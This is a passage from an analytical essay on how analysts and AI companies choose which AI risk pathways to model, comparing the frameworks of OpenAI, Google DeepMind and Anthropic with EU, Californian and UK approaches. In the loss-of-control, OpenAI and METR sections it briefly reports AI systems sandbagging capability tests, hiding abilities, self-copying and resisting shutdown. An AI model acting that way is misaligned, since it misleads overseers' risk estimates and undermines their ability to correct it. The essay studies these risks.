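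Later that year, a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. TEPCO applied that assumption in 2008 and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres. The main reactor buildings stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO's managers asked the engineering society to study the method further and left the defences as they were.

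On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 or 15 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out most of its backup power. Three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's investigation concluded in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the plant's ground level could cut off all power.

The 2008 figure was an upper bound well above the ground the reactors stood on, so TEPCO couldn't safely dismiss the pathway. It is easy to be too harsh in hindsight, because the figure rested on a disputed assumption and a company that built a sea wall after every alarming calculation would waste a lot of money. But TEPCO could have moved or waterproofed some backup generators while experts argued about the remaining questions.

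People often make the mistake of treating the last disaster as the worst that could happen. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to worry only about losses no greater than those from recent floods. Analysts who choose AI scenarios from past attacks risk overlooking larger harms in the same way.

### The harms that AI lists tend to miss

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Those that do still tend to leave out certain kinds of harm.

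Murray and colleagues added a few novel elements for variety, but they preferred attacks that had been common in the past. This makes their selection less likely to include unprecedented attacks, such as an AI worm spreading through self-driving cars. A rule based on historical frequency will always reject attacks that have never happened.

Murray and colleagues defend their selection by arguing that new attacks will probably matter little over the next 12 months. This is reasonable, since criminals tend to keep using methods that work, but the argument is weaker over longer periods. Suppose new kinds of attack cause 5% of the risk today, and that risk doubles every six months while the risk from familiar attacks stays level. New attacks would then cause 17% of the risk after one year and 46% after two. The method was published in December 2025, so anyone still using the selection in 2027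 will need a new argument for it.

The defence also concerns expected losses, and an attack that adds little to the average could still cause the worst year. Countermeasures, insurance and police units already exist for familiar attacks, but a new kind of attack may do a lot of damage before anyone works out how to stop it.

Murray and colleagues say their method isn't designed for harms that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. It needs someone or something that acts, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. If thousands of employers each hire slightly fewer people, for example, there is no attack to count or single step to block.

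People also tend to underestimate undramatic harms. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged that accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. The causes they underestimated tended to be unspectacular and to kill one person at a time. Newspapers showed a similar bias and ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease.

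A rough estimate is often enough to show that a diffuse harm belongs on the list. If AI cost a million workers an average of $10,000 in earnings, the total loss would be $10 billion, about as much as the damage from the NotPetya cyberattack. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because some of the lost wages would reach other people as lower prices or higher profits. An analyst who excludes labour disruption because a method can't handle it should give that reason and list the harm as unquantified, because readers may otherwise assume the risk is small.

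There is no record of people permanently losing control of a powerful AI system, so the analyst has no baseline to multiply. The analyst has to estimate the whole risk directly, starting with how often an AI system might try to escape its limits and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

Murray and colleagues believe their method can be adapted to loss of control, but they haven't tested it there. Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts also lack a shared catalogue of steps for loss of control like the one MITRE provides for hacking. Without either a record or a catalogue, experts will find it much harder to notice that a list is incomplete.

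Loss of control could also affect the other models. If an AI system deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous skills, every risk estimate that uses those scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if they added this possibility to their models, along with the chance that testers fail to bring out a system's full abilities, it would matter more than any other parameter. This possibility therefore deserves attention even from an analyst who only cares about cyber attacks.

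The selection misses harms that have no suitable test, because SaferAI's method links each estimate of uplift to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. Murray and colleagues require a benchmark that researchers already accept, that is relevant to the scenario, and on which the best AI systems still score well below the maximum. For simplicity, they also exclude benchmarks that use another AI system to grade the answers or that consist of many small questions.

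These rules are sensible for getting consistent numbers, but they exclude many tests of persuasion and manipulation, which often have no fixed answer to check. If the analyst then drops the pathway for lack of data, the choice of tests has determined which risks are quantified. It would be better to keep the pathway and ask experts for a rough range that isn't based on a benchmark.

The requirement for unsolved benchmarks creates another difficulty, because benchmarks stop qualifying as AI improves and solves them. An analyst could therefore run out of usable tests first in the areas where AI is most capable.

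### How to find what is missing

The car experiments suggest that people should make their own lists before they see anyone else's. Two teams can list pathways independently and then use the overlap between their lists to estimate roughly how many both have missed, the way ecologists estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose one team lists 30 pathways, the other lists 25, and 15 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's pathways (15 of 30), so its 25 are probably about half of all pathways, which makes the total about 50. Together the teams have found 40, so about ten are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. Teams that read the same papers will miss some of the same pathways, so the true number missing will be higher than estimated.

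It helps to choose teams with different backgrounds, for example one of cybersecurity specialists and one of people who investigate fraud or industrial accidents. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe argued that outside evaluators should be able to check, challenge or extend a developer's own risk models. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation shouldn't provide services to a developer and later audit it, because that would create a conflict of interest.

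Analysts can also reserve some of their modeling time for scenarios without precedent. Suppose there is time for five models, and the best familiar candidates would be worth $50 million, $30 million, $20 million, $12 million and $8 million. Using the fifth model for an unprecedented scenario would give up $8 million, or 7% of the total value. If a model of an important overlooked pathway would be worth $100 million, the switch raises the expected total as long as it has more than an 8% chance of finding such a pathway.

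There is little direct evidence on how large the reserve should be. One model in five seems a reasonable start, and analysts could change the proportion once they see the results from the reserved models. They should not use the usual scoring rules to fill the reserve, because those rules would select the familiar attacks again.

Reviewing real incidents has a better record. The Browns Ferry fire showed that a fire could disable several safety systems. Decades later, *Risk Methods Insights Gained From Fire Incidents* (Nowlen, Kazarians and Wyant, 2001) reviewed real fires for ways to improve the risk models. Someone analyzing AI risk can similarly check which pathway on the list each new incident report fits, and the incidents that fit none are the most informative.

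Reviewing incidents is harder for AI than for fires. Jackson and colleagues note that incident reports often omit which AI tools were involved or how much they contributed, and that companies may prefer to publicise their successes. Participants in their workshop suggested an independent body to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation, which was set up because airlines were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. Incident reviews also can't reveal harms that haven't happened yet, so they work best alongside the reserved models.

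### Evidence that should change the ranking

Even a complete list needs revising. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop didn't agree on how often to update risk models, but generally thought that important new evidence should prompt an update, not just a fixed schedule. A schedule can be too slow when AI is improving quickly and waste effort when little has changed.

Three pieces of evidence from 2026 show how this could work. The first is the number of software flaws recorded that year, which had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article published that month by the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers used stayed near 1.4%.

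Because there are many more flaws, even a steady share being exploited implies about 1,400 exploited flaws by mid-November, compared with fewer than 700 in all of 2025. This increase is a good reason to move up pathways that begin with a software flaw, such as the ransomware attack on a smaller company. It has little bearing on invoice fraud, which mostly depends on deceiving people.

The increase is also partly good news, because defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it. The risk rises if criminals use the flaws before companies install the fixes. Rescreening should therefore account for how quickly the likely victims update their software. Small companies without security staff may be the slowest.

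Evidence from biology, by contrast, is a reason to lower the estimated uplift for beginners, and perhaps to spend the next month of expert time on something else. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

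But a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose the participants were split evenly, 5% of novices succeeded without AI, and AI doubled that to 10%. About four people would succeed in one group and eight in the other, and the trial would fail to find a significant difference roughly four times in five. An analyst who initially put the chance of such a doubling at 50%, and otherwise expected no effect, should lower that estimate only to about 46% after a trial that found no significant difference.

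The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models available now. It could justify moving a scenario about untrained attackers down the list, but not removing biological weapons from the list.

The third piece of evidence concerns the tests on which SaferAI based its cyber estimates, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests AI systems on flaws in real software. According to SaferAI, the best model in late 2025 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated Cybench, solving nearly all the tasks the company could test it on.

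Cybench is saturated, so it can no longer separate one model from the next. SaferAI's estimates for an AI that solves every task now apply to the parameters that depend on Cybench, but they would stay the same for any stronger model. Cybench also no longer meets SaferAI's rule for choosing benchmarks. Analysts need a harder test, and they should reconsider any cyber scenario they rejected because AI wasn't yet good enough.

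BountyBench could help check the models. Murray and colleagues say that one of their ransomware models predicts that attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI saturates the benchmark, enough for companies that track cyber attacks to notice. If AI saturates BountyBench and no such increase appears, the analyst should lower the estimate or look for something holding the attackers back.

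### Proposed triggers for screening again

Analysts should write down their triggers for redoing the selection in advance, because an inconvenient result is easy to explain away after it arrives. The following triggers are proposals. Their thresholds are untested judgments, and analysts should adjust them as they gain experience.

| Proposed trigger | What to screen again | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
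| A leading AI model scores above 90% on a benchmark used in the estimates | Every pathway that uses the benchmark, and those rejected for lack of uplift | Usually up |
| A model does something that an upper bound assumed it couldn't do | Every pathway whose bound relies on that assumption | Up |
| A relevant yearly count, such as exploited flaws or reported frauds, doubles or halves | Pathways that depend on that count | Either |
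| A controlled trial measures how much AI helps real people | Pathways with similar users and tasks | Either |
| An incident or near miss fits no pathway on the list | The whole list, starting with similar incidents | Up |
| A developer adds or removes a major safeguard | Every pathway that the safeguard affects | Either |
| Six months pass without any of these | The whole list, with at least one new reviewer | Either |

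The last trigger is there in case nobody notices the others. It would add little work, since an expert who spent one minute per rating could rate all 140 of SaferAI's grouped combinations for likelihood and severity in under five hours.

Most of the triggers depend on knowing which assumptions support which pathways. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a record of each assumption, the evidence for it and how confident the analysts are. They suggest checking the record against incident databases, reports from companies that track attackers, and logs of how people use AI models.

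A trigger should lead to a decision by a set date. The analyst might build a model, publish a new upper bound, or recommend a safeguard straight away. Asking for more research is reasonable only if someone decides what to do in the meantime. TEPCO's managers made the mistake of asking for more research without making that decision.

After screening again, it may still be better to finish the model in progress before starting another. Suppose a half-finished model would be worth $8 million and needs two more weeks, while a model of a newly urgent pathway would be worth $20 million and needs eight. Finishing the current model yields $4 million a week and switching yields $2.5 million, so the analyst should finish it first unless the new risk can't wait two weeks. If the current model still needed six weeks, it would yield only about $1.3 million a week, and the analyst should switch.

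## How do companies, regulators and governments choose now?

The largest AI companies mostly choose broad categories of risk, such as biological weapons, and decide how capable a model must be before each becomes a concern. They don't rank individual pathways by expected harm. The European Union and California have each defined which risks matter, and the British government plans for national emergencies with one main scenario per risk.

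### How AI companies pick their categories

OpenAI has the most explicit test. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
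- **Severe:** at least one plausible pathway would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** without advanced AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. OpenAI suggests the tools available in 2021 as the comparison.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could repair it.

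Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The framework dates from April 2025 and is still in use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the higher of the framework's two cybersecurity thresholds.

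The first criterion requires a little scenario building, because analysts have to describe how a harm would happen to show that it is plausible. The fixed comparison with 2021 is also useful, because it gives them a baseline that won't shift as attackers adopt AI.

The "measurable" criterion is harder to defend as a way of finding the largest risks. It directs attention to the risks that available tests can measure, a habit that Touzet and colleagues criticised. OpenAI reduces the problem by keeping a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on tests than in real use. One of OpenAI's possible responses to sandbagging is to use a conservative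 upper bound on the model's true ability.

The severity criterion applies to a whole category, so cybersecurity qualifies if just one pathway could kill thousands of people. An analyst with 140 combinations of attacker, target and attack couldn't use the criteria to choose which to model first.

OpenAI credits Meta with some of these ideas. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 used four similar criteria, without a separate one for measurability, and worked backwards from catastrophic outcomes to the pathways that could cause them. The criteria are so broad that the choice depends mostly on the people applying them, and the two companies ended up with different lists. Only Meta's included economic damage from large-scale fraud, and only OpenAI's included AI self-improvement.

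Google DeepMind also works from pathways. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, staff identify the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm. They then work out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm, which becomes a Critical Capability Level. This resembles finding a minimal cut set in a fault tree, except that the items in the set are a model's capabilities.

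The April 2026 version added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but less than severe. A model that reaches neither kind of level counts as an acceptable risk, because it shouldn't be able to contribute much to the scenarios. This is similar to screening by upper bound, but without quantifying the remaining risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

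Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. The first covers AI that could help people with basic training make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new types. The third covers misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) in settings where it could do serious damage. The fourth covers AI that automates research.

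Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover at least these four threats and give the company's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. The policy doesn't fix those criteria in advance. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic chose "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" and gave its reasons. Publishing the criteria lets outsiders challenge them, but choosing by salience tends to favour dramatic harms over gradual ones.

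Ease of measurement affects Anthropic's choices too. The research threshold could apply to energy, robotics or weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it finds that field easier to assess. Its better reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner.

The three current company frameworks differ most on cyber attacks and manipulation:

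| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad the harm must be | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe", with a lower tier for "significant" | Existential threats, or the destabilisation of global systems |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Included | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Included | No threshold |
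| Cyber attacks | Tracked | Included | No threshold |
| Manipulation | Handled elsewhere | Included | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Included | One threshold |
| Misaligned AI | Mostly research | Included | One threshold |

A company may address a risk even if one of its frameworks leaves it out. Anthropic, for instance, also has a usage policy and does separate research on AI's effects on society. But the four thresholds in its framework leave out the field in which SaferAI built all nine of its quantitative models. This difference isn't surprising, because Anthropic was looking for threats to civilisation rather than a field that suits quantification.

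### One pathway, two frameworks

Suppose a criminal group bets that the shares of several large banks will fall. It then uses an AI model to hold long, friendly conversations with ten million of their customers, and persuades many of them that their savings are in danger. Customers rush to withdraw their money, three banks collapse, and the resulting recession costs $300 billion. This pathway is invented, and another analyst might judge it differently, but it could go through OpenAI's criteria like this:

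| Criterion | Does the bank run meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. Rumours have started bank runs before, and each step leads to the next. |
| Measurable | Doubtful. A test can show whether a model changes one person's mind, but not whether it could start a run. |
| Severe | Yes, at $300 billion. |
| Net new | Yes. With the tools of 2021, a criminal group couldn't afford ten million personal conversations. |
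| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes. The banks would fail within days. |

The pathway meets four criteria and probably fails the fifth, so it wouldn't justify a tracked category. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework, through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

Google DeepMind would class the same pathway as harmful manipulation. Staff would test whether the model was persuasive enough to reach the relevant capability level. If it was, they would have to judge whether the safeguards reduced the risk enough before releasing it. If the damage were $30 billion instead of $300 billion, the pathway would also fail OpenAI's severity criterion, but it could still fall within Google DeepMind's manipulation domain, which covers misuse that could reasonably cause "large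 scale harm".

Google DeepMind still has the measurement problem, though. If its tests are a poor measure of whether a model could start a bank run, a model could stay below the manipulation level and still be able to start one. Including manipulation as a category usefully keeps people looking at the risk, but the company still needs a scenario that connects persuasive conversations to failed banks.

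### What the European Code leaves open

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since August 2, 2026.

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models and concerns "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks that come from those models' capabilities. Signatories work through the risks in stages:

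- **Measure 2.1, identification.** They list risks that could come from the model, covering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They draw on past incidents and information about similar models, then decide which risks are systemic.
- **Measure 2.2, scenarios.** They write scenarios for each risk they have identified.
- **Measure 3.3, modelling.** They model each risk, building on the scenarios and using methods that are at least state of the art.
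- **Measure 3.4, estimation.** They estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

Every signatory must include four risks, regardless of the first stage's results: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A company can't drop one of these for lack of a good test. The bank run would belong in the analysis as harmful manipulation, since it involves deceiving a large population through personal conversations.

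The Code is much less specific about the scenarios within each risk. Measure 2.2 calls for "appropriate" scenarios but sets no minimum number and leaves the number and level of detail to the company. One signatory might write a single scenario for each of the four risks, and another might write 50 for cyber attacks alone. Both would have to persuade the Commission that their choice was appropriate.

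Companies have almost as much freedom in choosing a method. Under Measure 3.4, an estimate can be a probability distribution, a position on a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate". A company could therefore identify, write up, model and estimate a risk without producing a number. The phrase "state of the art" may narrow this freedom over time. If quantitative models of cyber attacks become common, a company that gave its estimates only in words would find it harder to argue that its methods were up to date.

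This flexibility has advantages. A fixed quota of scenarios could lead companies to write many near-copies, and requiring them to estimate the probability of loss of control might produce figures with almost no evidence behind them. But the Code would be easier to enforce if each company had to list the scenarios it rejected and explain why.

Some companies now keep one document for their own priorities and another for the law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the European and Californian rules. It covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks the Code requires. OpenAI therefore covers manipulation in its legal document but leaves persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework, which it still describes as its foundation. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements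 that go beyond its policy.

### How California filters by severity

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

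The definition of catastrophic risk limits which risks count. A foreseeable and material risk counts only if a model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

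California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage is far below OpenAI's "hundreds of billions", so a computer worm that did $10 billion of damage to property would meet the first but not the second. Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe sets an even higher bar, which is one reason the company can't comply with the law just by reusing its own policy.

A severity filter can exclude a risk with a large expected loss. Suppose one kind of attack costs $900 million every year, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of costing $2 billion, which is an expected loss of $200,000 a year. The billion-dollar test excludes the first, even though its expected loss is 4,500 times as large, and keeps the second unless a regulator decides that so small a chance isn't "material".

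The words "single incident" have an even greater effect. If AI-assisted criminals committed 100,000 invoice frauds of $100,000 each, the victims would lose $10 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. A worm that did the same damage in a day could count as one incident.

The rule on human oversight also excludes some very large attacks. If people used AI to write a destructive worm but directed the attack themselves, it might fall outside the cyber part of the definition. The rule for weapons, by contrast, covers a model that merely helps. The definition would probably exclude the bank run too, because people direct it and most of the cost comes from a recession, not from damaged or stolen property.

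A severity threshold suits SB 53's purpose of preventing disasters, and it gives developers a clear idea of what to look for. But the threshold doesn't show which pathways contribute most to expected harm. A developer that modelled only the pathways in the legal definition would leave out most of SaferAI's scenarios.

### One scenario per risk in the United Kingdom

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a secret government assessment of the emergencies that could seriously affect the country. The 2025 edition covers 89 risks, from floods to terrorist attacks. Like the EU's Code, the register has to cover a wide range of threats, but the officials behind it have a rule for choosing the scenario.

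For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely ones. They estimate its likelihood over two years for deliberate attacks and five years for accidents and natural hazards, and place it in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. They then score its impact from 1 to 5 on measures such as deaths, economic cost and disruption to essential services, and plot the results on a risk matrix.

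The method is practical because its main purpose is planning. A hospital or fire service needs to know roughly how many casualties to prepare for, and one demanding scenario gives it a target. The method also gives each risk at least a rough numerical likelihood, which most AI company frameworks do not.

A single scenario can represent a risk badly, though. Suppose a type of flood has a 1% chance of killing 50 people and a 0.1% chance of killing 2,000. The expected deaths are 0.5 from the smaller flood and 2 from the larger. If officials exclude the larger flood as too unlikely, they leave out four-fifths of the expected deaths. If they use it as the single scenario, they may plan well for the disaster but give the impression that floods of this type are very rare.

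The pandemic entries showed how much the choice matters. Before 2020, the government planned mainly for influenza, with a worst case of hundreds of thousands of deaths. It treated new infectious diseases as a separate and much smaller risk, suggesting in the 2017 register that an outbreak might cause up to 100 deaths in the UK. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people there.

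The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each risk, including how different emergencies might combine. It also criticised planners for focusing on coping with the worst case instead of preventing it. An earlier Royal Academy of Engineering review of the government's method had also called for several scenarios per risk. A House of Lords committee had argued in 2021 that the process gave too little attention to unlikely but extreme events. Entries in the register now describe some variations on the main scenario, but the matrix still shows each risk in a single position.

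Analysts of AI risk could easily make the pandemic mistake. If a team picks one detailed scenario to represent all cyber attacks, it may prepare carefully for ransomware but hardly at all for a worm. A second scenario in which the attack works differently would probably be more useful than a more severe version of the first.

The register has no scenario specifically for AI. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time rather than arriving as an emergency, but has said that it could also make some acute risks worse. Since 2025, the government has analysed chronic risks in a separate publication.

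This arrangement avoids counting the same harm twice. A cyber attack on the electricity grid has one entry, whether or not the attackers used AI. But the entry gives one likelihood for all such attacks, so a reader can't tell how much of it comes from AI. Someone deciding whether to restrict an AI model needs to know how much the model adds to that likelihood, and would have to estimate this separately.

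### How much gets a number after selection

Companies use numbers mainly to define capabilities. OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement includes an AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic would consider its research threshold crossed if AI capabilities progressed twice as fast as they otherwise would have, and automation of research was a plausible cause. For example, if normal progress were equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase each year.

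Such figures mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but they don't measure how likely it is to cause harm or how much harm it would cause. A capability threshold can still be a good basis for action. If a model reached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold before the company had specified adequate safeguards, the framework would require OpenAI to halt further development, without first estimating the number of attackers. But thresholds can't be used to compare the remaining risk from cyber attacks with that from biological weapons, or to add the two together.

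Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to a full assessment. Anthropic (2026) says they "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are mostly expressed in words rather than numbers. For example, the company concludes that severe, hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and that if it existed, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

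Combining two claims like these means multiplying probabilities, so the result depends heavily on the numbers a reader attaches to the words. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%, the chance of unmitigated harm is 0.01 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.3%. Another reader who takes them to mean 10% and 55% would get 4.5%, 15 times as high. Both readings are reasonable in ordinary English, but a regulator might accept the first risk and reject the second.

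Anthropic's report sets out its argument as a series of claims, assesses specific pathways, lists its limitations and separately claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. This has an advantage over giving a single probability, because critics can see which claim to dispute, including the claim that the list of pathways is good enough.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined that argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate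 for confidently ruling out misalignment".

They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a finding of low risk is reassuring only if the same process would have given a different answer in a more dangerous case. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and an assessment reports "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A report of "low" then reduces the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 14%. (These figures are invented.)

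Anthropic also withheld examples from the public version of the report, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their own review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

METR has had similar doubts about how Anthropic assesses automated research. In May, METR (2026) published a review that had originally found that the February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the subject, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the text. The reviewers had much more access to private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models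 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

These reviews are good evidence that a mainly qualitative assessment can reach a believable conclusion without supporting it well. They don't show that a quantitative one would have done better. If nobody knows whether a model is hiding its abilities, replacing "unlikely" with "3%" adds no evidence. But a quantitative assessment would have shown how much of Anthropic's low estimate came from the models' limited capabilities, the part that will disappear first as the models improve.

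### Numbers where possible, scenarios elsewhere

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, June 2025) proposes a way to decide which kind of assessment each risk should get. The memo came out of an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Risk tiers are categories of expected harm, each with a set of safeguards fixed in advance.

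The memo recommends that analysts estimate likelihood and severity in numbers where modelling is possible. Where the numbers would be too uncertain, they should define the tiers by scenarios or, if that is also impossible, by what a model can do.

Cyber attacks are the memo's main candidate for quantification. Organisations already report incidents, and AI will probably cause minor harm to weak targets before major harm to strong ones. Those early cases would let analysts check their models. Loss of control is harder to quantify because its possible outcomes vary widely. Caputo and colleagues consider damage to the information environment or to fundamental rights inherently difficult to quantify.

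To build a scenario-based scale, analysts choose representative scenarios. The top tier is a scenario that happens in full, and lower tiers are partial versions of it. In the invented bank run, the lowest tier might be a model persuading a few customers to move their savings, the next a run on one small bank, and the top the collapse of several large banks. The tiers show everyone what would count as the risk getting worse, without anyone having to invent a probability.

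Companies tend to start with capability thresholds, which the memo treats as a last resort. They use them even for cyber attacks, where the Oxford group thought the risk could be quantified. The memo acknowledges that they do this because capability tests are fairly simple to run and avoid much of the uncertainty in a full risk estimate. But the tests may understate what a model can do, and they don't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

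Several contributors to the memo, including Campos, Murray and Papadatos, also develop quantitative risk models, so their preference for numbers isn't surprising. The memo doesn't give precise criteria for when an estimate is too uncertain to use. The width of the range isn't a sufficient test, because even a very wide range is good enough if every figure in it would lead to the same decision.
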